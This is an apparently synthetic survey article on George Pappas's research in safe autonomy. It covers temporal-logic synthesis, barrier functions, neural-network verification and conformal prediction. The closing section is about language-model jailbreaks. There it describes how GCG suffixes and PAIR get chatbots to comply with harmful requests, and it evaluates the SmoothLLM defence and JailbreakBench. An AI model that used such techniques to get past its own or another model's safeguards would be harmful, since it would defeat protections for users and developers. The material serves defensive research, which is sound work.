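# George J. Pappas on safe autonomy, formal methods and defending language models against jailbreaks

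## Pappas's career and his methods for proving that machines behave safely

George J. Pappas is a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how to prove that machines behave safely. Control theory is the mathematics of feedback. A controller measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and corrects the difference. Engineers use control theory for aircraft, engines and robots, whose motion they can describe with equations. Pappas and his co-authors have combined it with formal methods, the part of computer science that proves that a program or circuit meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must always, never or eventually do. More recently they have turned to systems that nobody can describe as neatly, including neural networks, chatbots, and robots that take their plans from a large language model (LLM).

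### Career and the 2025 lecture

Pappas studied at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and then at the University of California, Berkeley, where he completed his doctorate in 1998, according to the author biographies in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009). He was already working on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Exaly's bibliographic listing *George J Pappas* (2024) includes a 1998 hybrid-systems study of air traffic conflicts. When Berkeley named him a distinguished alumnus in 2021, the citation listed hybrid systems first among his contributions to control theory (Lerner, 2021, *George Pappas Named Berkeley EECS 2021 Distinguished Alumnus*).

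Penn hired Pappas in 2000, and he later chaired its Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering for nearly 12 years. Magubane (2026), in *Two Penn Engineers Named AAAS Fellows*, lists him as associate dean for research and innovation and director of the Raj and Neera Singh Program in Artificial Intelligence. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2024 for his work on "safety-critical cyber-physical systems". Wojcik (2024), in *George Pappas Elected to the National Academy of Engineering*, gives modern avionics, self-driving vehicles and autonomous robots as examples of such systems. More than fifty of his former students and postdocs now hold faculty posts.

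That last figure comes from the announcement of a lecture, *Control for A.I. Safety* (2025), which Pappas gave in April 2025 and again in July as a conference plenary. He notes that AI systems increasingly control physical machines but still make many errors. They are also open to jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Pappas argues that control theory can supply safety filters, components that sit between the AI and the machine and change or block dangerous commands. The tools he names include temporal logic synthesis and control barrier functions. This is more a research programme than a result, and how far it can succeed depends on what those tools require, which is easiest to see on the simpler machines they came from.

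### Hybrid systems

A thermostat is about the simplest example of a hybrid system. The room's temperature changes continuously, while the heater switches on or off when the temperature crosses a threshold. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* gives the standard formal model for such systems, the hybrid automaton, which consists of a set of modes, an equation of motion for each mode, and conditions for jumping from one mode to another. A car with a gearbox and a robot that stops searching and starts grasping can both be modeled this way.

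Switching makes proofs hard because a system can be stable in every one of its modes and still become unstable if a controller switches between them at the wrong moments. A computer also can't check every state, as it might for a small circuit, because a position or a temperature can take infinitely many values. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) note in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that the automatic checking problem is undecidable for most systems of this kind, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. According to *Hierarchical Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, a research proposal from Penn's PRECISE Center, the best available methods had worked only on small examples.

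Much of Pappas's work avoids this obstacle. He and his co-authors replace the continuous system with a simpler one, often finite, and show that a proof about the simpler system also holds for the real one.

### From a specification to a controller

Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, applied this idea to robots that have to visit places in a certain order. Their robot followed the same plan whatever happened around it. Four years later, Kress-Gazit and colleagues added sensors so the robot's behaviour could depend on what it detected.

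The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that adds "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". These words can be combined. For example, "always eventually in room 5" requires the robot to keep returning to room 5 for as long as it runs.

In the paper's main example, a robot searches a floor of 12 regions for a target named Nemo, which can appear in four of them. If the robot detects Nemo, it must stay where it is and turn its camera on. If Nemo disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. The designer divides the floor plan into convex polygons, gives each one a true-or-false variable ("the robot is in region 5"), and adds variables for the camera and the Nemo sensor. The whole formula has the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, then the robot performs its task". Here the main assumption is that the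 sensor reading can change only in the four regions where Nemo can appear.

An algorithm then treats the formula as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment picks any sensor readings the assumptions allow, and the robot picks its next region and action. If the robot has a strategy that wins whatever the environment picks, the algorithm writes it out as an automaton, a finite chart of states joined by arrows labeled with sensor readings. For unrestricted LTL, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a narrower class of formulas, for which the running time grows with the cube of the number of states, and report that this class covers most of the tasks they encountered.

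The last step is to turn the chart into motion. Each arrow between neighbouring regions corresponds to a small feedback controller, which drives the robot from anywhere in its current polygon into the next one without entering any other. The chart satisfies the formula and the small controllers follow the chart, so the robot's actual path also satisfies the formula. Engineers call a controller built this way correct by construction.

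The method is also useful when the designer gets the rules wrong. In a larger example, the robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points across 35 regions, under ten rules. One rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. Another told the robot to start herding any dog it detected unless it was already herding a cat. The first draft of a third told it to start herding any cat it detected unless it was already herding a mouse. No behaviour satisfies all three rules if a dog and a cat appear at the same moment, so the algorithm produced no controller. A programmer writing the code by hand could easily have missed the clash until it happened. A later review by Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman describes the result of synthesis in general as either a controller or a proof that the specification is infeasible.

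The guarantee holds only if its assumptions hold, and some of them are strong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors and a fully known environment. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, where Nemo cannot be, the automaton has no next state to move to. If someone carries the robot to another room, execution will most likely halt. The automaton's size also limits the method, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of sensors and actions. In 2009 an automaton with 50,000 states took about an hour on a desktop computer.

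### The robustness degree

An LTL formula is either true or false, which is a crude way to judge a physical machine. A car that stays far below the speed limit and one that stays just below it both pass, although a gust of wind could make the second fail. Fainekos and Pappas therefore proposed a score, the robustness degree. They defined it for metric temporal logic, which adds deadlines to LTL, and other researchers later adapted it to signal temporal logic (STL), a related language for measured quantities.

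The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. If a signal satisfies the specification, its robustness degree is its distance from the nearest signals that violate it. If the signal violates the specification, its robustness degree is its distance from the nearest signals that satisfy it, with a negative sign. For example, if the specification is "speed always below 5" and the recorded speeds are 3, 4 and 4.2, the margins are 2, 1 and 0.8, and the robustness degree is the smallest of these, 0.8. The speeds would still satisfy the specification after any disturbance that shifts them by less than 0.8.

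Computing the exact distance is impractical for complicated formulas, so Fainekos and Pappas give a recipe that scores the formula piece by piece. A basic statement's score is the signal's distance from the boundary. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, "always" takes the smallest over time and "eventually" the largest. The recipe can underestimate the distance, which is the safe direction for an error. For example, a signal might stay at 0 under a rule that it must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but the recipe scores each half of the rule at 1 and returns 1. The recipe is exact for satisfied formulas that use only "and" and "always", such as the speed limit.

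Three readings also don't show how fast the car went between them. If engineers know that the speed never differs by more than 0.5 from the nearest reading, they can conclude that it stayed below 4.7 and therefore within the limit throughout. Fainekos and Pappas work out general conditions of this kind, under which the result of checking the samples also holds for the continuous signal.

The score also helps engineers search for failures, a practice called falsification. Suppose they can vary the slope of the road and the throttle in a simulation of the car. Unlike a true-or-false test, the score shows how close each passing run came to failing. An optimisation program can therefore run the simulation, get 0.8, make the slope a little steeper, get 0.3, and continue in that direction. A run that scores −0.1 is a counterexample, and the engineers have the exact inputs that produced it.

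A search that finds no negative score is much weaker evidence, since infinitely many runs remain untried. The robustness degree can sometimes let one simulation cover all runs from nearby starting conditions. If those runs all stay within some distance of the simulated run, and the simulated run's score is greater than that distance, then they all satisfy the specification. In *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, Fainekos and Pappas build on this for linear systems with uncertain parameters, which requires a way to prove that two systems stay close.

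### Approximate bisimulation

Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, indefinitely, with identical outputs. This definition works well for software, but a model of a furnace that is wrong by a thousandth of a degree fails it. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed this requirement to approximate bisimulation, in which the outputs only have to stay within a fixed distance of each other. Exact bisimulation is essentially the case where that distance is zero.

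To establish a distance, they look for a function of the two systems' states whose value is never smaller than the gap between the outputs. Whatever one system does, the other must also have a response that keeps this value from growing. If the value starts at 0.3, the outputs can stay within 0.3 of each other indefinitely.

In the speed example, suppose a simple model stays within 0.3 of the real car. If the model scores 0.8 on the speed limit, the real car obeys the limit with at least 0.5 to spare. If the model scores only 0.2, the real car might still break the limit, and the engineers would need a better model or a slower car.

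Fainekos, Girard and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal logic motion planning for dynamic robots*, used the same reasoning to plan for robots with inertia. They planned for an idealised robot that can change velocity instantly, then proved that the real robot, whose motors only set its acceleration, can follow it within a known error. The error in metres is at most twice the idealised robot's top speed in metres per second, provided the real robot can accelerate hard enough. Before planning, they shrank every area the robot must visit, and enlarged every area it must avoid, by that error.

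This safety margin can rule out routes that the real robot could take. At a top speed of 0.2 metres per second, the error bound is 0.4 metres, so a gap 0.8 metres wide between two forbidden areas closes completely on the altered map, and the planner finds no route through it. Halving the top speed reopens the gap.

*Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) describes how an algorithm can build a finite model within a chosen distance of a continuous system and transfer the model's controller to that system. This works if the system is incrementally input-to-state stable, which roughly means that two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs draw together. A pendulum balanced upright does not meet this condition unless another controller stabilises it first.

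### Control barrier functions

The methods so far do most of their work before the machine starts. A control barrier function limits commands while it runs. It is a function h of the machine's state that is non-negative on the safe states, and the controller may only issue commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a(h),

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it gets there. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

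Let h be a robot's distance to a wall in metres, and let a(h) = 0.25h. When the robot drives straight at the wall, h falls at the robot's speed, so the condition limits that speed to a quarter of the distance per second. The robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 4 metres away, and at 0.25 metres per second from 1 metre away. A safety filter built on this rule passes on any command that satisfies it and replaces any other with the closest command that does. The filter works regardless of how the original command was produced, which is why the idea appeals to people working on AI. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a heavy robot, h would have to allow for braking distance.

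Researchers outside Pappas's group also use barrier functions. In *Foundations for Safe Autonomy*, Ames (2025) makes them central to a similar argument for combining machine learning with control theory. Pappas's group has worked on learning them from data.

### Attacks on sensors and the privacy of data

All of these controllers act on sensor readings, which an attacker may falsify. Several papers listed on the GRASP Lab's page *George Pappas* are about attack-resilient state estimation, which is meant to recover a machine's true state despite false readings by using spare sensors and the known equations of motion. If a machine has three speed sensors and an attacker controls at most one, the two that agree give the true speed. The mathematics extends this idea to sensors that measure different things and to noisy readings, where the aim is to keep the error within a bound.

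Jerome Le Ny and Pappas studied a different problem, in which the data are accurate but private. A filter here is an algorithm that turns a stream of measurements into an estimate, such as traffic speed from the positions of many phones. Their *Differentially Private Filtering*, which Exaly dates to 2014, adds random noise so that one person's data barely changes the probability of any published output. The noise makes the estimate less accurate, and the amount needed depends on how strongly the filter responds to one person's data.

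### What the proofs need

Every proof described here needs a model of the machine, with a bound on the model's errors, and a specification written in advance. The robot near the wall is safe because an engineer knew how its commands change its distance from the wall, and because someone had already specified that it must not hit the wall. Pappas has described how machine learning makes the model less reliable. In a talk titled *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in the Feedback Loop*, he pointed to crashes of driverless cars and attacks on neural networks as evidence that perception by deep learning is brittle and can lead to catastrophic decisions. When a neural network estimates the distance to the wall, the barrier condition applies to the estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, the robot can satisfy the condition and still hit the wall.

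## Guarantees for controllers that contain neural networks

Anyone who has a neural network controller's weights can write out the formula that turns sensor readings into commands, but the formula's size makes it hard to analyze. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A very common one, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so it acts like a switch with two positions. A controller with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100 combinations of positions, too many for a method that examines the modes of a hybrid system one by one.

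By 2018, programs could check a neural network on its own, proving, for example, that speed readings between 3 and 4 always produce a braking command. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Verisig* that this isn't enough, because the command changes the machine's speed, which changes the next reading. A proof therefore has to follow the loop around many times. The existing programs handled functions made of straight-line pieces, but most machines are described by nonlinear equations. Cameras add another difficulty because nobody has an equation for the images a street will produce.

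### Verisig

Ivanov and his co-authors, who include Pappas, turned the network into something that hybrid-system tools could already handle. They considered networks whose activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of this curve at any point is σ(1 − σ), so the sigmoid solves a differential equation. To compute σ(x) for one neuron, they start a new variable g at 0.5 and let it follow

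dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g)

for one unit of artificial time. At the end of that time, g equals σ(x). All the neurons in a layer do this at once. The system then jumps to a new mode, where the results become the inputs of the next layer, and the clock starts again. A network with L layers becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes, which the engineers connect to the hybrid system that describes the machine.

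This translation is exact. A program called Flow* then approximates the states the combined system can reach by computing sets that enclose all of them. If the sets contain no unsafe state, the machine is safe. Otherwise, the machine may be unsafe, or the sets may be too loose.

One test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Researchers usually count the problem as solved if the car earns an average reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car would earn at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 pieces to keep the sets tight. Flow* proved the property for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a run from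 −0.6 earned only 88. That piece is a twentieth of the range, so an average over random trials could easily have hidden the weakness.

In a second test, they proved that a simulated quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps. The proof took up to an hour for each of 16 sets of starting positions. The controller chose among eight fixed actions, so the number of possible action sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the flight. When they analysed networks without the machine, the running time grew only linearly with the number of layers.

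Newer tools are much faster, but the controllers they check are still small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for such tools, which Verisig entered in earlier years. In 2026 four other tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The cruise control benchmark has a network of five layers with 20 neurons each, and a vehicle-steering benchmark has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. According to the report, unsolved problems still keep verification from working on the very large networks used in many real applications.

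*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests a new tool on discrete-time versions of the benchmarks in the 2025 suite. The tool handled the cruise control problem in half a second and solved 10 of the 12 instances, two more than its closest competitor. For four of those ten, the specification is false, so the tool computed the reachable states without certifying anything. None of the six tools compared solved the other two instances, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft.

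A failed check can still help improve a controller. Ivanov and colleagues suggested retraining the Mountain Car network with more runs from the failing positions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure that turns failed reachability checks into constraints for repairing the controller. The procedure relies on controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells, which makes the analysis easier.

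### Semidefinite programming and LipSDP

Another way to deal with activation functions is to forget their exact shape. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, keep only some inequalities that the functions obey. For example, if the input of a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by some amount u between 0 and d. As a quadratic constraint, this reads

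u(d − u) ≥ 0.

The ReLU satisfies this constraint, as do many other functions, so anything that follows from the constraint holds for the ReLU too. The method assigns a non-negative weight, called a multiplier, to each constraint and searches for multipliers that together rule out every unsafe output. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. If it finds such multipliers, the network is safe for all inputs in the chosen set. If it finds none, the network may still be safe, because the constraints also allow behaviour that the real network never shows.

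Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same idea to bound how fast a network's output can change. Pappas is again a co-author. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. If a controller has L = 2 and a sensor is off by 0.1, the command is off by at most 0.2. For a classifier, the constant gives a minimum size for any change to the input that could alter the answer, and halving the bound on L doubles the size that engineers can certify.

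The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This bound can be much larger than the true constant. For example, the function f(x) = r(x) − r(x), where r is the ReLU, is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. As a network, it has two neurons with input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1). Each set of weights has norm √2, so the bound is 2.

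LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab, Robey and their co-authors, does better. Suppose the input changes by d and the outputs of the two neurons change by u and v, so that f changes by u − v. With a multiplier of 1 for each neuron, the semidefinite program in effect finds the identity

d² − (u − v)² = (d − u − v)² + 2u(d − u) + 2v(d − v).

The first term on the right is a square, and the slope constraints make the other two non-negative. So u − v is never larger in absolute value than d, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. No other choice of multipliers gives a smaller bound, because the constraints allow u = d and v = 0.

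They don't express that the two neurons are identical and always move together. The most accurate version of LipSDP tries to use such facts by adding a constraint for every pair of neurons. In the example, this lowers the bound to 0, the true value. But Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed with a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that the added constraint is false in general.

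Their network has the same weights as the example, apart from signs. It uses the tanh activation function, and its neurons add constants called biases to their inputs before applying tanh. With biases of −1 and 1, the output closely follows a cosine curve, whose slope reaches about 1. LipSDP's test includes the weights but not the biases, so the version with pairs still returns a bound arbitrarily close to 0. The same can happen with ReLUs. The function r(x) − r(x − 1) has the example's weights and a slope of 1 between 0 and 1. Any bound that depends only on those weights must therefore be at least 1, and LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron already achieves that.

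The correction doesn't affect the versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer. It also doesn't affect the earlier safety test, because that test compares pairs of neurons at a single input, where the constraint holds. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still introduces LipSDP through the lemma that Pauli and colleagues disproved, so anyone who implements the method from that description should allow only one multiplier per neuron.

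On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the per-neuron version gave tighter bounds than the two rival methods that Fazlyab and colleagues tested. Its running time rises quickly with width, from 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons to about 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also bounded a network of 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by splitting its 500 layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the simple method.

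Pappas also co-authored *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which breaks LipSDP's large matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. This helps most with deep networks. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms. Semidefinite verification has a similar problem, since the computation it requires grows with the cube of the problem's size. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a bound derived from semidefinite programming into a faster method that passes linear bounds from layer to layer.

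### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

Lipschitz bounds are also useful when the learned component is the safety filter. An engineer can write a barrier function by hand for a robot near a wall, but writing one for a car in traffic is much harder. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) propose learning the function from recordings of an expert who kept the system safe, such as a human driver who avoided collisions. They assume that the equations of motion are known and use an optimisation program to search for a function that meets the barrier condition on the recorded data.

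Meeting the condition at the recorded states does not by itself prove that it holds between them. After training, engineers have to verify that the function is negative wherever the machine is unsafe, and that every state it classifies as safe has at least one allowed command that satisfies the barrier condition. A Lipschitz bound lets them extend a check at finitely many points to a whole region. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of at least 0.3 at every recorded position, and the margin changes by at most 2 per metre. If every position in the region lies within 0.1 metres of a recorded one, the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. If some positions are 0.2 metres from the nearest recorded one, the argument fails and the engineers need more data or a smoother function.

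The amount of data required is the main obstacle to scaling this up. A grid with ten points per variable has 100 points for two variables and a trillion for the 12 variables of a quadrotor. Demonstrations have to cover the region where the engineers want a guarantee, though not the whole grid.

In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Lindemann, Robey and colleagues extended the approach to machines whose state can be inferred only from sensor readings. Their guarantee requires dense data and error bounds for two models, one of the machine and one that links sensor readings to states. They used the method to learn control laws from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. The bound on the camera model's error is probably the hardest assumption to justify on a real road, where it has to hold in light and weather missing from the data.

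Pappas is not an author of either paper, though he co-supervised Robey's doctorate. In later work on the problem, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) draws on methods that infer which constraints an expert was respecting, and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) uses barrier functions in imitation learning.

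### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires only a record of a neural network's past errors, not its weights or a bound on its worst error.

Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers compare 99 such predictions with what the pedestrians actually did, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th smallest is 0.6 metres, the next prediction will be off by at most 0.6 metres with probability at least 95%. This is because, if all orders of the 100 errors are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, for n errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the engineers round (n + 1)(1 − δ) up to a whole number k and use the kth smallest error. With fewer than 19 errors, they can't get a finite bound at the 95% level.

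The argument doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method scales much better than the proofs above. The bound is valid even for a poor predictor, but it will be large. The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration data and over the cases the robot meets. If one pedestrian in 20 is a running child, the robot could be right about almost all the adults and wrong about almost all the children, and still meet the guarantee.

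In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland, Shim and Pappas apply this to robots that move among other agents. The robot predicts the other agents' paths, and its planner keeps it outside a circle around each predicted position. The calibration errors determine the circle's radius. A plan usually covers many moments, and a 95% guarantee at each moment does not ensure 95% for the whole plan. One simple remedy is to divide the allowed 5% failure probability among the moments. With 20 moments, each may fail with probability at most 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration runs instead of 19.

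Lindemann, Qin, Deshmukh and Pappas used conformal prediction for runtime verification, which means judging during a run whether the system will satisfy its specification. Their method predicts the rest of the run and computes its robustness degree in signal temporal logic. If the predicted robustness degree is 0.8, and calibration shows that predictions exceed the real value by at most 0.5 with probability 95%, then the real robustness degree will be at least 0.3 with that probability. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever this lower limit falls below zero.

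All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. It holds if the engineers draw the calibration runs and the new run independently from the same distribution, which is how the planning paper models the other agents. The robot's own movement can break this assumption. If the engineers recorded pedestrians with no robot present, people may step aside or stop when the robot drives towards them, and the predictor then makes errors that didn't occur on the recordings. Collecting new data with the robot present helps only partly, because the new errors change the radius, which changes the robot's route, and people may react differently to the new route.

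Adaptive conformal prediction relaxes the assumption by updating the bound during operation. If the last prediction missed by more than the bound allowed, the algorithm makes the next bound more conservative; otherwise it makes the bound slightly less conservative. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because it limits how often the bound fails over a long period but doesn't rule out a failure at the moment when a pedestrian is closest. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), by Dixit, Lindemann, Pappas and others, uses this method. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines the 2022 paper's predictor with shields, which block a planner's unsafe actions. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planning methods of this kind.

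### From worst-case to probabilistic robustness

Researchers have made the same shift from worst cases to probabilities in how they train networks. In adversarial training, the training program searches for the small change to each input that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Fazlyab and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness have lower Lipschitz bounds. But in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, networks that were more accurate on altered photographs were less accurate on unaltered ones.

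Probabilistically robust learning trains a network to be correct for most small changes to an input instead of every one, so that a few very rare changes don't dominate training. Robey's thesis also describes methods for natural distribution shift, where conditions such as weather or lighting differ from those in the training data. These methods learn a model of the variation and use it to train the network on altered images. For specifications, risk-aware STL similarly replaces the robustness degree of a single run with a measure of risk over many random runs, such as the average score of the worst 5%. Finite-sample guarantees for learned control give the amount of data needed for a fitted model or controller to come within a given error of the best one, with a given probability.

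## SmoothLLM: defending language models by voting over altered prompts

Pappas has worked on both attacking and defending chatbots. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which he co-authored, showed that a program called PAIR could jailbreak several leading chatbots in about twenty queries.

Language models are too large for reachability tools and Lipschitz bounds, and many developers keep their models' weights secret. Pappas and his co-authors proposed SmoothLLM, a defence that needs neither the weights nor retraining. It sends the model several altered versions of each prompt and takes a vote on the answers.

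### JailbreakBench

Pappas also co-authored *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks and defences. Before it, researchers had no agreed way to test either. They calculated costs and success rates differently, and many withheld their attack prompts or code, or relied on commercial models that kept changing.

*JailbreakBench* standardises most of these choices. It lists 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories, and defines a threat model, which states what an attacker may know and do. It also supplies a judge, a program that decides whether an answer counts as a jailbreak. For the tests in Robey's thesis, the judge is the language model Llama-3-70B. A leaderboard tracks the results, and an archive of attack prompts lets people test new defences against the same attacks.

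The attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that succeed, depends heavily on such choices, as two papers Pappas co-wrote show. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2024 to include the benchmark's requests) reports that PAIR succeeded in 4% of attempts against an undefended Llama 2. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 86% for the same attack on a model of the same name and size, using 50 requests from an older collection and a different judge. A defence that let through 10% of attacks would seem ineffective if compared with the 4% rate but very effective if compared with the 86% rate.

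### How SmoothLLM works

Robey and colleagues began by listing what a defence should do. It should lower the attack success rate, both in tests and provably, even against attackers who know about the defence. It should leave ordinary answers usable, since a model that never answers is safe but useless. It should also avoid retraining, need few extra queries, and work with any model, including those whose weights are not public.

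Their method exploits a weakness in GCG, an attack by other researchers. GCG searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. These suffixes worked in 98% of attempts on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available models from 2023. When Robey and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in each suffix, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of alteration. Language models can usually understand a sentence with a few typos, but similar changes are much more likely to stop a suffix found by search from working.

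SmoothLLM makes N copies of every incoming prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert extra characters, replace characters scattered through the prompt, or replace one unbroken run of them. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as safe or jailbroken. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote, counting a tie as safe, and returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the result.

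If ten copies of an attack produce eight refusals and two harmful answers, the user gets one of the refusals. If six of the answers are harmful, the user gets a harmful one, even though the judge has already flagged it. Majority voting makes more sense in randomized smoothing, the method that inspired it, where an image classifier votes over noisy copies of a picture and must output a label. A chatbot could instead refuse whenever the judge flags any answer, but then every false alarm would block a legitimate user.

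### Results and costs

Vicuna and Llama 2 are long out of date, so the original results are mainly of historical interest. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies, which required one extra query, lowered it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

A simpler defence, the perplexity filter, did just as well against GCG. It rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which includes most gibberish. On JailbreakBench's requests, GCG succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM, averaged across four models. The case for SmoothLLM therefore depends more on PAIR, whose prompts read like normal language. SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter lowered it to 36%. On Vicuna, though, PAIR still succeeded in 47% of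 attempts against SmoothLLM.

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation. GCG needed about 256,000 queries and at least 90 minutes to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM answered a prompt in about four seconds using ten copies. But the attacker runs that search only once per suffix, while the defender has to generate N answers to every prompt, and most prompts are harmless.

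SmoothLLM also reduces ordinary performance, because the model receives only altered copies of the user's prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies, each altered in one continuous stretch covering 5% of the prompt. With ten copies and scattered replacements, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 62.1% and Vicuna's to 66.1%.

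Robey and colleagues also tried a variant with a vote that leans towards "safe". Whenever the vote comes out safe, the variant answers the unaltered prompt. They report that this restored normal performance on a test of following instructions and stopped about as many attacks as the standard version. The published description probably contains an error, because the variant as described couldn't have produced these results. If every altered copy of an attack gets a refusal, the vote is safe, and the variant then answers the original attack.

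Altering more characters doesn't always help. With 20% of characters altered, the models often replied that the prompt made no sense. The judge used for GCG checked only for stock refusal phrases, so it counted some of these replies as jailbreaks. This raised the measured attack success rate when SmoothLLM used few copies of the prompt.

### The certificate

SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, a proved bound on failure that holds if its assumptions hold. Suppose each altered copy gets a safe answer with probability p, independently of the others. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N answers are safe, which has probability

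Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and p = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With p = 0.2, it succeeds only 3.3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only when p is high enough.

To calculate p, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable. This means that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed, and succeeds otherwise. Let the prompt have m characters, s of them in the suffix, and let SmoothLLM replace M characters chosen at random. Then

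p = Σ [C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] · r(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and s.

The fraction is the probability that exactly i of the M replacements land in the suffix. The factor r(i) is the probability that at least k of those i replacements change the character, since a random replacement is sometimes the same as the original.

The SmoothLLM paper mistakenly prints C(M, i) where this formula has C(s, i). If a prompt has three characters, two of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces one, the replacement lands in the suffix with probability 2/3, but the printed formula gives 1/3. For the paper's average Llama 2 prompt, with 10% of the characters replaced, the printed formula would put p below 0.00002. The paper's charts show high probabilities of success, so the mistake is probably only in the text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*,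 give the correct term, but Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, repeat the wrong one.

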